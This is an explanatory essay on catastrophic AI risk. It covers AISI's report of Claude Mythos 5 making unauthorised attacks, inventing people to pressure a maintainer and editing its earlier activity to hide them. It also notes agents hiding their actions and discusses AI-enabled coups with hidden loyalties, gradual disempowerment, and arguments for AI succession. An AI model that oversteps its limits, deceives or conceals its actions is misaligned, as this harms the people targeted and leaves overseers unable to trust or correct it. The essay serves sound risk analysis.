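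The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It ran a simulated hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer in charge, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

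AISI had left the internet connection on and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. But the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

Mythos 5 may have believed that the people were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the scenario in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reports that the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. Anthropic's own review, *An alignment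 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". For the larger argument, the replays are more worrying than the incident itself, because they suggest that a model can recognise that an action is off limits and still take it.

Serious cases still seem to be rare. Anthropic had earlier found four incidents in which its testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a mistake had connected it. The company then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as bad as those four. It is less clear whether newer models behave better. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their good behaviour may not carry over to real work. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain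 attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's newer model, Astra, made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

Nobody was hurt in any of these cases, but people disagree about how reassuring that is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls the agents that attacked Hugging Face a "fanatically devoted collective" and thinks that a more capable group with the same flaws could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast leaves out what defenders with better AI might do in the same period, and the damage he describes is far short of human extinction. But he has good reason not to be reassured by the lack of victims. In several of its cases, AISI judged that the margin between failure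 and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. That vigilance will be less effective against a more capable attacker.

The incidents are evidence against the bleakest version of the argument, in which there is no warning at all. These systems misbehaved while they were still weak enough for people to stop them, and investigators could read their reasoning, so OpenAI and AISI could try to fix what had gone wrong. This works only as long as AI systems are bad at hiding what they do, and the agents at OpenAI were already trying to hide their actions.

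### Misuse, even if AI is aligned

Nielsen thinks humanity would still be in great danger even if developers solved these problems and AI did what its users wanted. In his view, the fundamental question is how much destructive power AI creates, whoever ends up using it, not whether AI gets out of control.

This kind of catastrophe can happen only if there is a cheap and easy way to kill most of humanity. Nielsen calls this a "recipe for ruin", and Bostrom calls the idea that such recipes exist the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nobody knows whether it is true. One candidate is an engineered virus. Another is mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, which the immune systems of many species might fail to recognise. Many of the scientists working towards mirror life have publicly given it up because of the danger. So a recipe can stay undiscovered if the few people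 able to find it agree not to look, but that agreement becomes harder to reach and keep if AI gives many more people the same ability.

AI would then have to supply the dangerous knowledge. Nielsen argues that AI can hardly avoid doing so, because any deep understanding of nature has both good and terrible uses. Quantum mechanics, for example, made modern electronics and much of modern medicine possible, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons, and nobody could have had only the benefits.

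An aligned AI can refuse to help a murderer, so the safeguards also have to fail, but a failure in one system is enough. Armies, and developers who publish their models for anyone to modify, will set different limits from a company that sells chatbots. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone who wants to cause a pandemic. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this works well for openly released models of proteins, but that the protection may not survive further training by someone else. The number of possible developers also keeps growing. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) points out that small groups with modest budgets could soon beat GPT-3, a language model that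 had cost a large team a great deal of money only a few years earlier.

Somebody must also want to do it. Few people do, and most of them are not very competent. But the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise, and its leaders tried to bring about the end of the world. Their chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, far fewer than they had hoped. Nielsen fears that AI will give groups like this the competence they have lacked.

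Even a competent group has to obtain materials, make the weapon and release it, and society has the most chances to intervene during these steps. Governments can control laboratory equipment, companies can screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and the police can watch for suspicious purchases. AI can help with all of this and with vaccines. Nielsen considers this the best objection to his view. People have usually allowed new inventions and dealt with problems as they arose, and he thinks there are thousands of successes for every failure like leaded petrol.

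His answer is that the approach works only if the problems arrive slowly enough, and that nature sometimes surprises even the experts. William Leahy, an American admiral who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, adds the 1954 Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb, which its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, and the unexpected fallout caused many deaths. These are fair examples of experts being badly wrong, but they don't show that a recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen has also warned of a "hubris in pessimism", which leads people who can't think of a solution to conclude that there is none. In the 1970s, for example, many people were certain that population growth would end in disaster.

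Nielsen's most controversial claim is that work on alignment may be making things worse, though he writes that he desperately hopes he is wrong. Safety researchers developed the method that made ChatGPT polite, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and ChatGPT's success helped set off the present race. Nielsen is persuasive that alignment is not enough, but it is much harder to show that alignment research does more harm than good. That would require knowing how far AI would have come without it, and whether the less obedient systems people would have built instead would have been any safer.

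### How AI could lead to war

AI could also cause a catastrophic war between states, even if every system obeys its owners and no terrorist gets hold of one. For this to happen, a government would have to believe that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive advantage, that a rival is about to build it, and that attacking now is less dangerous than waiting. Fear of a rival's growing power is an old cause of war. A state about to become much stronger may promise not to abuse its position, but its neighbours cannot hold it to that promise later, so they are tempted to attack while they still can.

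Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to threaten one another's AI projects for this reason, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if those fail, with strikes on data centres. They think the threat could keep the peace, because a country has less reason to attempt dominance if it knows its rivals will sabotage the attempt. This depends on governments knowing how far along their rivals are. Satellites can detect data centres but not better training methods, which have produced much of the recent progress. A government that guesses wrong might attack a project that was no threat, or wait too long to stop one that was.

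A limited attack would become an existential threat only if it grew into a much larger war. Nuclear powers have so far avoided large-scale war with each other, partly because each expects to be able to retaliate after a surprise attack. AI that could track hidden submarines would undermine that expectation, and a false rumour that a rival had such AI might be almost as bad. Leaders could also hand over too much of the decision to launch to machines to save time. Nielsen gives the example of the Soviet Dead Hand, a system designed to launch a nuclear counterattack automatically if the country's leaders were dead.

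Governments can reduce the danger at each of these steps. They can inspect each other's large computing centres, promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, and keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. They have used similar measures before, such as arms inspections and hotlines. There is less evidence about this route than about loss of control, since no government has yet faced a rival on the verge of superintelligence. But fear of a rival can do damage even without a war, because a government that thinks it is losing a race has a strong reason to skip the tests that might reveal an AI with hostile goals.

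## How the risk compares with nuclear war

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released in May 2023, did much to make the comparison between AI and nuclear war famous. Its signers said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...".

The 2023 Statement on AI Risk compared AI and nuclear war as global priorities, without comparing their probabilities. People could sign it without believing that AI is as likely as nuclear war to kill large numbers of people, or that the treaties that limit warheads would work on software. The statement also compared different outcomes, since it referred to extinction from AI but only to war with nuclear weapons, which most forecasters expect some people to survive. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published it, wanted to open up discussion and show worried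 experts how many others agreed with them.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who made modern AI possible, signed the statement, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Statement on AI Extinction* noted at the time that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but Meta's had not. A few signers had worked on nuclear danger for years, including Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist who studies nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities might cause.

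Several signers have since estimated the risk, and their estimates differ widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, at over 80%, Bengio at 20% and Hinton at 10% to 20%. (Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years and is not worried about the risk, gave less than 0.01%.) *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Hinton recently told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but also said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Bengio and his co-authors don't commit to a number in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), but they point out that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is bad enough.

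### The estimates side by side

Toby Ord made the best-known comparison in *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the following century at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war. His estimates are one well-informed person's judgement, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* asks whether he understates how uncertain they are. The nuclear estimate may also be out of date, since Ord concludes in *The Precipice revisited* (2024) that the risk of nuclear war has grown because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race.

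In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people spent several months forecasting threats to humanity. About half were experts on such threats, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events a year or two ahead. They argued in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win money for persuading others.

Other estimates come from surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Between 41% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave extinction or something similarly bad a chance of more than 10%. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, who typically spent nine hours on their answers.

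The newest figures are from 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the views of an expert panel in May and June. In September the institute put similar questions to four leading AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the median of their answers alongside the panel's overall forecasts. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at AISI, gave a much higher figure in *Time* in October. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving intends the figure to show that the most basic debates about AI safety are still open, and does not claim that it is precise.

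| Estimate | Event | By | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tournament, experts on each risk | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.55% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 2.1% | 4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | No date | 5% | – |
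| Nuclear experts, 2024 | At least 10 million people die | 2045 | – | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million people die | 2045 | – | 1% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 5% | – |
| Four AI models, 2026 | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 12% | – |
| Irving, 2026 | Everyone dies | No date | About 50% | – |

(All the group figures are medians. The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction.)

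The superforecasters thought nuclear war nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but they thought AI five times as likely to kill everyone. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, they thought it would be hard for nuclear war to kill everyone because a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic. A severe nuclear winter could still prevent the survivors from growing food, but the forecasters disagreed sharply about how severe it would be. A hostile AI could keep looking for survivors, though some forecasters doubted that it would.

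The 2026 panel estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe. For a nuclear catastrophe of the same size by the same date, the tournament's superforecasters estimated 4% and its nuclear experts 8%. The comparison is loose because different panels made the estimates four years apart, but it suggests that the risk from AI is similar in size to the risk from nuclear war, even on fairly cautious numbers.

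### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the gap comes from people answering different questions. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a better than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. Damage of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, which helps explain why these estimates sound far worse than anything the 2026 panel expects. Summaries can blur such differences. In September 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go very badly with AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute later reported this as a 25% chance of human extinction.

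Estimates also depend on which future people imagine. The 2026 panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 10% if by then it can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical work. Irving believes that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, so Irving's 50% should be compared with the panel's 10%.

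Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average estimate of 50.5% before the event began. AI researchers had given an average of 16.2% to a very similar question. People who already worry about AI are more likely to attend such an event. The tournament may have had a milder version of this problem, since 42% of its experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes these risks seriously. Ignorance may lower other estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

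In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, than in percentages. Readers discussed this result in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One of the institute's employees thought that the format would sway experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament had not tested this.

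In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side moved much, and that one of the best questions they found would close the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty. Much of the disagreement was about how soon AI would become dangerous, since over the next thousand years the worried group gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI and the sceptics gave 30%.

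### How far to trust them

Nobody can build a track record of predicting extinction, so the best available check on the tournament's participants is how they did on short-term questions, 38 of which now have answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Accuracy on the short-term questions did not go with any particular view of the long-term risks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared more recent forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had again underestimated AI more than AI experts had.

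This is a good reason to distrust the lowest estimates from 2022, because many superforecasters then suspected that progress in AI was mostly hype. It is a weaker reason to believe the highest estimates, since knowing what AI will be able to do isn't enough to know what it will do to people. The experts in 2026 had seen the recent progress and still gave 5%.

The AI models' 12% is also hard to judge because researchers still need to learn how far AI forecasting skill carries over to unusual questions, as Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. On ordinary questions, AI systems now match the best human forecasters. The four models also disagreed, giving between 1.5% and 7.5% for a catastrophe by 2050.

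Vague words can do more harm than false precision, though Harford doubts that trading such numbers is a good way to start a serious conversation. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30% and told President Kennedy that it was "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean the odds were good, as Williams and colleagues recount. The estimates for AI are good enough to show that the risk is not negligible, but far too weak to distinguish a 5% risk from a 15% risk.

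### A yearly risk and a single gamble

Nuclear war is a state risk, which builds up for as long as the arsenals exist, while launching a superintelligence is mostly a transition risk, which people run once. To compare them, suppose that the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% in any given year. The chance of getting through one year without a war is then 0.995, and the chance of getting through forty years is 0.995 multiplied by itself forty times, or about 0.82. So

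chance of nuclear war within 40 years = 1 − 0.995^40 ≈ 18%

That is larger than a single 10% risk. But the nuclear risk takes about 21 years to reach 10%, and is only 4.9% over the first ten years. Nuclear war would therefore rank above the AI risk for someone planning for forty years, but below it for someone planning for the next decade.

The 0.5% figure is only an illustration. Williams and colleagues converted earlier surveys into yearly rates of about 0.05% to 2.2%. The forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* gave a 0.35% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022, and thought an accident or a false alarm was the most likely route to escalation.

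| Yearly chance | Chance over 40 years | Time to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2% | 211 years |
| 0.35% | 13% | 30 years |
| 0.5% | 18% | 21 years |
| 2.2% | 59% | Under 5 years |

The lowest rate is for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and the highest is for any nuclear attack, so some of this spread again comes from different definitions.

The two disasters are also not equally bad. The tournament's nuclear experts gave 8% to a nuclear catastrophe and 0.55% to extinction, which implies that about one nuclear catastrophe in fifteen would end humanity. If the same ratio held for the war in the example, an 18% chance of war would mean a chance of extinction of a little over 1%. A 10% chance of extinction from AI would be about eight times as large. (This leaves out a collapse from which the survivors never recover, which would narrow the gap.)

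The AI risk may also recur. If developers launched three generations of superintelligence, each with its own 10% chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 27%.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Hendrycks said in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that the world had managed to cooperate against the risk of nuclear war, and he called for the same level of effort on AI.

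The lesson is less hopeful if much of that record was luck. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Some of the tournament's forecasters counted near misses like this one and guessed how often they would lead to war. Others started from the fact that a nuclear catastrophe has never happened. One team found that the choice of starting point could change the estimate tenfold or more.

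AI accidents are easier to learn from than accidents involving nuclear weapons, provided that developers let outsiders examine them. AISI could replay its July incident in simulation and count how often the model attacked, but nobody can rerun the 1983 false alarm to see how often Petrov would report the missiles.

Deterrence works less well against AI risk than against nuclear war. It depends on leaders who can choose not to attack and whose own cities could be destroyed in return. Someone has to launch a warhead, but the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without anyone telling them to. A threat of retaliation also cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous system it believes is safe.

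Arms control relies on things that inspectors can find and count. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which countries make in large plants, and each new warhead needs more of it. A finished AI model is a file that a thief can copy at almost no cost, and inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy. But training a leading model still takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, so a verifiable agreement would probably have to start there.

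Unlike nuclear weapons, AI brings large benefits in everyday use, and its makers earn money from that use. Governments keep warheads in the hope of never using them, and ordinary people lose nothing when a government scraps a few. Nuclear power is a closer parallel, because countries can run reactors while inspectors check that no fuel goes into weapons. But the same AI model can do both useful and dangerous work, so inspectors would have no equivalent material to track.

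### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a form of deterrence for AI in 2025. Under mutual assured destruction, each nuclear power knows that if it attacks another, it will be destroyed too. Under their version, "mutual assured AI malfunction", each power knows that its rivals will use cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bombing to sabotage any attempt it makes to gain sole control of superintelligence.

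The three think something like this standoff already exists, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. They want to make it more stable. Governments could say in advance what would provoke them, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people.

Critics doubt that the parallel works. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but a government that wants to stop a rival's superintelligence has to strike first. AI improves gradually, so no obvious line separates an ordinary training run from a bid for dominance.

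The threat may also be too weak. Nuclear retaliation would destroy a country, while a country whose data centre was wrecked would lose money and some months of work. A government that expected superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage might accept that loss, spread its computers over many hidden sites and try again. Its rivals could threaten something worse, but they would then be threatening war with a country that may have nuclear weapons.

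In defence of the proposal, deterrence can be useful without being certain, and governments will probably consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is wise to prepare for that. But the threat of sabotage mostly addresses the danger that one country will dominate the others. It does much less to reduce the danger that every country's AI is unsafe, and it could make that danger worse by driving projects into hiding, where outsiders can't test them.

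### AI as a way out of nuclear danger

Some people use the comparison to argue for building superintelligence. They point out that eight decades of diplomacy have not removed the nuclear danger, and say AI might help by checking that countries comply with treaties, making missile defence work, or finding ways to grow food in a nuclear winter. In the boldest version, governments would follow the advice of a superintelligence that belongs to no nation and has better foresight than they do. On this view, people who want to ban superintelligence should propose another way to end the nuclear danger.

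Astronomers see no sign of alien AI, which is weak evidence that nuclear war destroys more civilizations than AI does. A civilization that died in a nuclear war would leave little for anyone to notice, but an AI that had killed its makers might spread through space. The evidence is weak because intelligent life may be very rare.

It is true that keeping the arsenals forever is not a safe alternative, but the numbers support the argument less strongly. Suppose superintelligence removed the nuclear danger completely but carried a single 10% chance of extinction. If nuclear war were as bad as extinction and had a yearly risk of 0.5%, the nuclear risk avoided would match the risk from AI after about 21 years. If only one nuclear war in fifteen would end humanity, matching the risk of extinction from AI would take about 300 years. In that case, waiting ten more years would add only a third of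 a percentage point to the chance of extinction from nuclear war. Waiting would therefore lower the total risk of extinction if it reduced the danger from AI from 10% to 9.5%.

AI may not remove the nuclear danger. If AI advances rapidly, the 2026 panel expects a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI, which leaves about 5% for all other causes. If AI advances slowly, the panel expects a 2% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI and attributes roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, which again leaves about 5%. These figures are medians, so subtracting them gives only an approximation, but the experts do not seem to expect rapid progress in AI to eliminate the other dangers.

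AI could make nuclear war more likely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) warns that countries are finding it easier to build AI into nuclear command and control systems. A country might also be tempted to attack a rival that was building a missile shield, because it could no longer retaliate once the shield was finished. Easier detection of missile submarines, another common fear, may matter less. The typical participant in the survey by Williams and colleagues would not raise their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe if it happened.

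Governments could also reduce the nuclear danger without superintelligence. The experts in that survey thought six policies together would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, which in the example would lower the forty-year risk from 18% to just under 10%. Their two favourites were a secure network for leaders to use in a crisis and regular reviews of how a launch could happen by mistake. They gave each a 15% chance of being put into practice.

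## Why human self-government matters, and who may decide to risk it

For most of the nuclear age, a few officials decided how many warheads to build and when to use them. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that citizens had not delegated these decisions. People who delegate a decision can take it back, and it was far from clear how voters could take these back. Superintelligence could make nearly every public decision similarly hard to take back. Even if everyone stayed alive and well fed, they would then lose self-government, which is the power to settle their common affairs themselves and to reverse their decisions.

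How bad that would be depends on why self-government is worth having. One reason is that it protects people's interests. Rulers who need votes can't ignore voters for long, and people are usually the first to notice when a policy is hurting them. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. A government that faces elections and a free press has strong reasons to send food in time.

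Self-government also lets people correct mistakes. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed asking how people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, instead of asking who should rule. On this view an election is valuable even if the voters choose badly, because they can choose again in a few years.

Neither of these reasons would apply under a ruler who looked after everyone and never made a mistake. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit offers one that still would. In *Republicanism* (1997) he describes freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody else has the power to interfere in your life at will, even if they would never use it. A slave with a kind master may go for years without a beating, but the master could order one at any time. Pettit has also used the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges her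 in almost everything. She does what she likes because he lets her, which Pettit does not count as freedom.

It is hard to know how much weight to give Pettit's argument. Many parents would accept a kind master in exchange for a cure for their child's cancer, and it isn't obvious that they would be wrong. But the argument shows that they would be giving up freedom, even if the master stayed kind forever.

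### Would a wise AI govern better?

Plato thought the wisest should rule, an idea Dahl called guardianship. Superintelligence strengthens the case for it. Human governments blunder into wars, neglect problems beyond the next election and depend on voters who know little about most policies. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that incompetent voters wrong their fellow citizens much as an incompetent jury wrongs a defendant. A superintelligence could read every law, talk to every citizen about what they need and foresee the effects of a policy far better than any ministry, and it would have no relatives to favor. People already trust pilots and surgeons with their lives, so it may seem odd to insist that amateurs govern.

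Dahl argued against rule by guardians in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Governing takes moral judgement as well as technical knowledge, and science can't determine how much liberty people should give up for how much safety. A patient trusts the surgeon to operate but still decides whether the operation is worth the risk. Somebody also has to choose the guardians and make sure they stay good. Dahl thought people become more responsible by governing themselves.

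The point about moral judgement is weaker against AI than against human experts, because a superintelligence might reason about ethics better than any philosopher. But choosing and checking an AI guardian is harder. The replays of Claude Mythos 5's attacks suggest that a system can know what is right without acting on it, and ordinary citizens would have little chance of telling a good guardian from one that only pretends to be good.

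A wise AI could also give advice without having power. If it can explain why a policy is good, people can adopt the policy themselves. Leaving them the final say then does harm only when the AI is right and fails to persuade them, though that harm could be terrible, for example in a pandemic. But people would also keep the power to stop the AI when it is wrong, and for now they can't reliably tell whether it is right or wrong. They can hand over more authority later if the advice turns out to be good, but they may not be able to take back authority they have already given up.

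### Losing control gradually

An adviser that is nearly always right can become a ruler without anyone deciding that it should. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen to a whole civilisation without a rebellion or a sudden jump in AI ability. People steer their institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they depend on them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than open steering. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

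Companies pay people to work, people spend their wages, and companies make what those people want to buy. Labour has received about 60% of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the money will go to whoever owns the AI, and companies will have less reason to care what ordinary people want. A company that keeps humans in charge on principle will lose business to companies that don't.

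People might not notice the change, because they could be getting richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers earn 60 of them. AI then makes the economy ten times as large, while the workers' share falls from 60% to 12%. They now earn 120 units, twice as much as before, but direct a much smaller share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. In a model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from economists, wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not be evidence of safety.

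Governments depend on people too, as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Governments funded by oil have less need to listen to their citizens, and one funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse to shoot at a crowd, which limits what even a dictator can do, but AI systems that run surveillance and drones might never refuse an order.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy human believers.

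These institutions may not keep one another in line. Voters could tax AI profits and share out the money, for example, but they would depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would protect themselves from the economy by becoming more vulnerable to the state.

For all this to happen, AI has to become better and cheaper than people at nearly all work, including management. Those who hold back have to lose out to competitors, and voters have to fail to stop the process while they still can. The last condition is the most doubtful. Pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has lived well off its oil and is still a democracy. These examples show that laws and habits can outlast economic need, but not for how long, since pensioners have children who work, and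 Norway still needs its soldiers and teachers.

Aligned AI could also help people defend themselves. A voter whose AI adviser was as good as any company's would learn early that she was losing influence, and advisers could help millions of voters organise. This is probably the best objection to the argument, but it holds only if people act on the warnings, and the companies that profit from the change would have excellent advisers too.

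*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) instead criticises such scenarios for assuming that technical progress would continue uninterrupted while people gradually lost their influence. Mass unemployment might bring down banks and governments, and AI companies need a stable society to supply them with chips and electricity. Such a collapse would make a slow, smooth loss of control less likely, but it would itself be harmful.

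Labour's share of the economy had barely moved when Kulveit and colleagues wrote, so their argument is still a forecast. Their mechanism is plausible because it requires only ordinary competition, not a malicious person or a rebellious AI. They have less support for their claim that the loss would be permanent and could end in extinction. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

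### Seizing power with AI

A small group could take power much faster. The best-known analysis of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. AXRP's interview about the paper, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), begins with how people stage coups without AI, a comparison that explains much of the danger. Anyone who wants to seize a country needs many helpers, and they can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, many South Korean soldiers deliberately stalled after their president declared martial law, and parliament voted against it within hours.

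AI could do the helpers' work. A president or a chief executive could replace officials, officers and engineers with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone inside a company could also train a hidden loyalty into AI that others come to rely on, so that an army's drones obey their commanders until the plotter needs them. Or the leaders of an AI project could keep its strongest systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy while everyone else has only weaker ones. The plotters might then turn the army against the government, build their own armed force, or dismantle the limits on an elected office one by one.

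The danger depends on the pace of AI research. A three-month lead over rivals gives a company a slightly better product if AI improves slowly, but it could be decisive if recursive self-improvement takes off. Solving alignment would not remove this danger and could increase it, because an AI that does exactly what its owner wants would not refuse to help its owner seize power.

Critics can point to obstacles that would slow down most plotters: the leading companies watch one another closely, their employees talk to journalists, and armies take years to buy and test new equipment. But plotters could get around all of these by building a hidden loyalty into an AI system, if testers failed to find it. Dictatorships have tended to weaken when the dictator dies, but a machine police force would not need to choose a new side and could keep enforcing the dead dictator's wishes indefinitely.

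The plotters would also have to trust their AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thinks that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters couldn't easily use humans to keep the AI under control at the same time. This risk gives a sensible plotter a reason to hold back, but a reckless one could go ahead and lose the whole country to the AI.

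Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that independent experts inspect it for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the strongest systems. Each remedy has a drawback. Sharing powerful systems widely makes it harder to keep them from terrorists. An AI that refuses unlawful orders has to judge which orders are lawful, which makes it a limited kind of guardian. But people already ask soldiers to make that judgement, and asking AI to make it is probably safer than building AI that obeys whoever owns it.

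### Should AI replace humanity?

Some people think humans *should* eventually give up control, a view critics call successionism. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants in *Mind Children* (1988).

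The moral case for handing control to AI is stronger than it may sound. If a mind matters because of what it thinks and feels, it shouldn't matter whether it runs on neurons or silicon. A civilisation of wiser and happier minds could be better than the present one. Parents already expect to hand the world over to their children, and humans could see AI in a similar way. Insisting on human rule only because it is human may be a prejudice like racism.

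Sutton also considers succession inevitable. He argues that no government represents all of humanity, that researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most power. But death is also inevitable, and people still have good reasons to postpone it. And the lack of a common authority is a political condition that people can change.

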